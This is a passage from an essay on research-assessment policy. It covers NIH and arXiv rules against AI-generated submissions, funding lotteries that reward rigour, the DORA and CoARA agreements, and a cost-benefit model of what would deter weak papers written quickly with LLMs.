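The NIH goes beyond disclosure by refusing to consider applications that AI has "substantially developed". If it discovers this after awarding a grant, it may refer the case for a misconduct investigation, withhold future awards or end the grant. It says it will use the latest detection technology. The University of California, San Francisco asks its investigators to certify that AI did not substantially develop their applications, according to its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. Signing makes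 it harder for investigators to claim ignorance, though it does not help anyone detect AI use.

Editors can more easily enforce rules about mistakes that careful authors would have caught. In May 2026 arXiv introduced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. CERN Courier reports that some authors returning from a suspension must submit peer-reviewed work, typically three papers, before arXiv lifts all restrictions.

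Invented references are the most obvious evidence on which to base such a ban. Zhao and colleagues estimate that arXiv's moderators catch about one in five papers that contain them. If each such paper had that chance of being caught, and arXiv suspended the author every time, someone who submitted five would have about a 69% chance of suspension. That would be a much stronger deterrent than a random audit of 2% of papers.

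arXiv may not have the staff to do this. A researcher quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* points out that thousands of manuscripts a year may qualify, and that arXiv would have to decide each case and hear appeals. If it punished only a few of those it caught, the ban would lose much of its effect. Software could find the suspicious references, but a person would still have to check them before arXiv banned anyone.

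### Funding lotteries for rigorous proposals

Caps, fees and bans don't change the rewards for publishing. In *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) simulated what happens when funders change part of the reward. In their model, competing laboratories need grants to do research, but hiring still favours those that publish the most.

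In their modified lottery, the funder sets a minimum standard of methodological rigour and draws winners at random from the applicants who meet it. This reduced false discoveries despite continuing pressure to publish. It worked best when journals also published more negative results and reviewers stopped more errors. Without funding that targeted rigour, those two reforms still made the published literature more accurate but were less likely to improve laboratories' methods.

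The minimum standard matters more than the lottery. If every laboratory could enter the draw, careless ones would win as often as careful ones, and hiring would still favour the careless. The lottery is useful because a long publication list gives a laboratory no advantage once it has met the standard.

The formulas in Smaldino and McElreath's original simulation show why the standard has to be strict. To meet a maximum false positive rate of 10%, a laboratory needs an effort of at least 35. A laboratory at that limit publishes about 1.5 times as many positive results as one with a 5% rate, but 53% of them are false, compared with 36%. Competition for jobs would therefore push laboratories to reduce their effort towards the minimum, though not below it if they could not survive without grants.

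Real funders cannot see a laboratory's false positive rate. They would have to judge rigour from details in a proposal, such as the sample size and analysis plan, and an LLM can write a rigorous plan for a team that does not intend to follow it. Grants also have no influence over researchers who do not need them, such as a team that mines a free health survey with an inexpensive AI subscription.

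Some funders already use lotteries, but not always to reward rigour. New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded its Explorer Grants by lottery since 2013. Assessors first check that a proposal is viable and could transform its field. These criteria measure ambition more than the chance of a false positive.

### Agreements to rely less on metrics

Two international agreements ask institutions to change how they judge researchers. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), published in 2013, asks them not to use journal-based metrics, such as the impact factor, to judge individual papers or scientists when making hiring, promotion and funding decisions. An institution could follow this advice and still count papers. The 2022 agreement that led to the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) goes further. Coalition members commit to relying mainly on qualitative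 judgement, supported by responsible use of numbers, and to abandoning inappropriate uses of metrics based on journals and publications.

There is little evidence that either agreement has changed who gets hired or funded. Most of the evidence comes from surveys of written rules, such as those by Lim and colleagues and by Holst and colleagues, which found that paper counts were still common. These surveys do not compare institutions before and after signing, so they cannot show whether the agreements made a difference. Institutions that had already begun to change may also be more likely to sign.

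In February 2020, China's science and education ministries told universities to stop paying cash bonuses for papers and to rely less on paper counts. Yet the surge in formulaic health papers with lead authors in China, described earlier, came after that, which suggests that the national reform may not have changed local hiring and promotion much.

Qualitative judgement also has drawbacks. Committees need more time to read papers than to count them, and a group of Dutch academics argued in a 2021 open letter that abandoning metrics would make assessment more arbitrary. Many reformers also favour narrative CVs, in which researchers describe their contributions instead of listing papers. An LLM can make almost any career sound impressive, so a committee reading a narrative CV would also have to check the work it describes.

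### What it would take to deter a weak paper

These measures act on different parts of a researcher's decision. An extra weak paper is worth submitting if

*a* × *v* > *c* + *p* × *L*

where *a* is the chance of acceptance, *v* the reward for a publication, *c* the cost of writing and submitting the paper, *p* the chance of being caught and *L* the loss that follows. Suppose a publication is worth 20 days of work to the author and the paper has a 50% chance of acceptance, so that submitting it brings an expected 10 days. If writing it takes 12 days, the author will not bother. If an LLM cuts that to 2 days, the author gains 8 days by submitting it. Any of the following changes would remove that gain:

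| What changes | Measures that change it | With an LLM | Level that removes the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of submitting | Fees, data and code requirements | 2 days | 10 days |
| Chance of being caught | Audits, suspensions for invented references | Close to zero | 1 in 5, if being caught costs 40 days |
| Payoff from quantity | Changes to hiring, grants for rigour | 20 days per publication | 4 days per publication |

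If the chance of being caught were 1 in 200, as in the earlier example of rare audits, the loss would have to be 1,600 days, or about seven working years. Caps do not appear in the table because they forbid papers over the limit but leave this calculation unchanged for every paper within it.

Requiring more time or money for each paper has the advantage of hardly affecting careful researchers. Eight extra days are a large burden on a two-day paper but add only 4% to a study that takes 200 days. For the same reason, start-up time favours larger samples in the model by Tiokhin and colleagues. However, a fee equal to eight days of a US professor's pay would be thousands of dollars, many times the median fee in economics and far more than many authors elsewhere could afford. Requiring data and code costs poorer authors less money, but AI tools are reducing the time needed to prepare them.

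Cutting the reward for publishing would not need constant adjustment as drafting gets faster, because a paper that brings no reward is not worth even an hour of work. But if a committee cut the reward for every paper from 20 days to 4, it would also discourage careful studies. It would have to cut the reward for weak papers alone, so someone would have to read papers closely enough to identify the weak ones.
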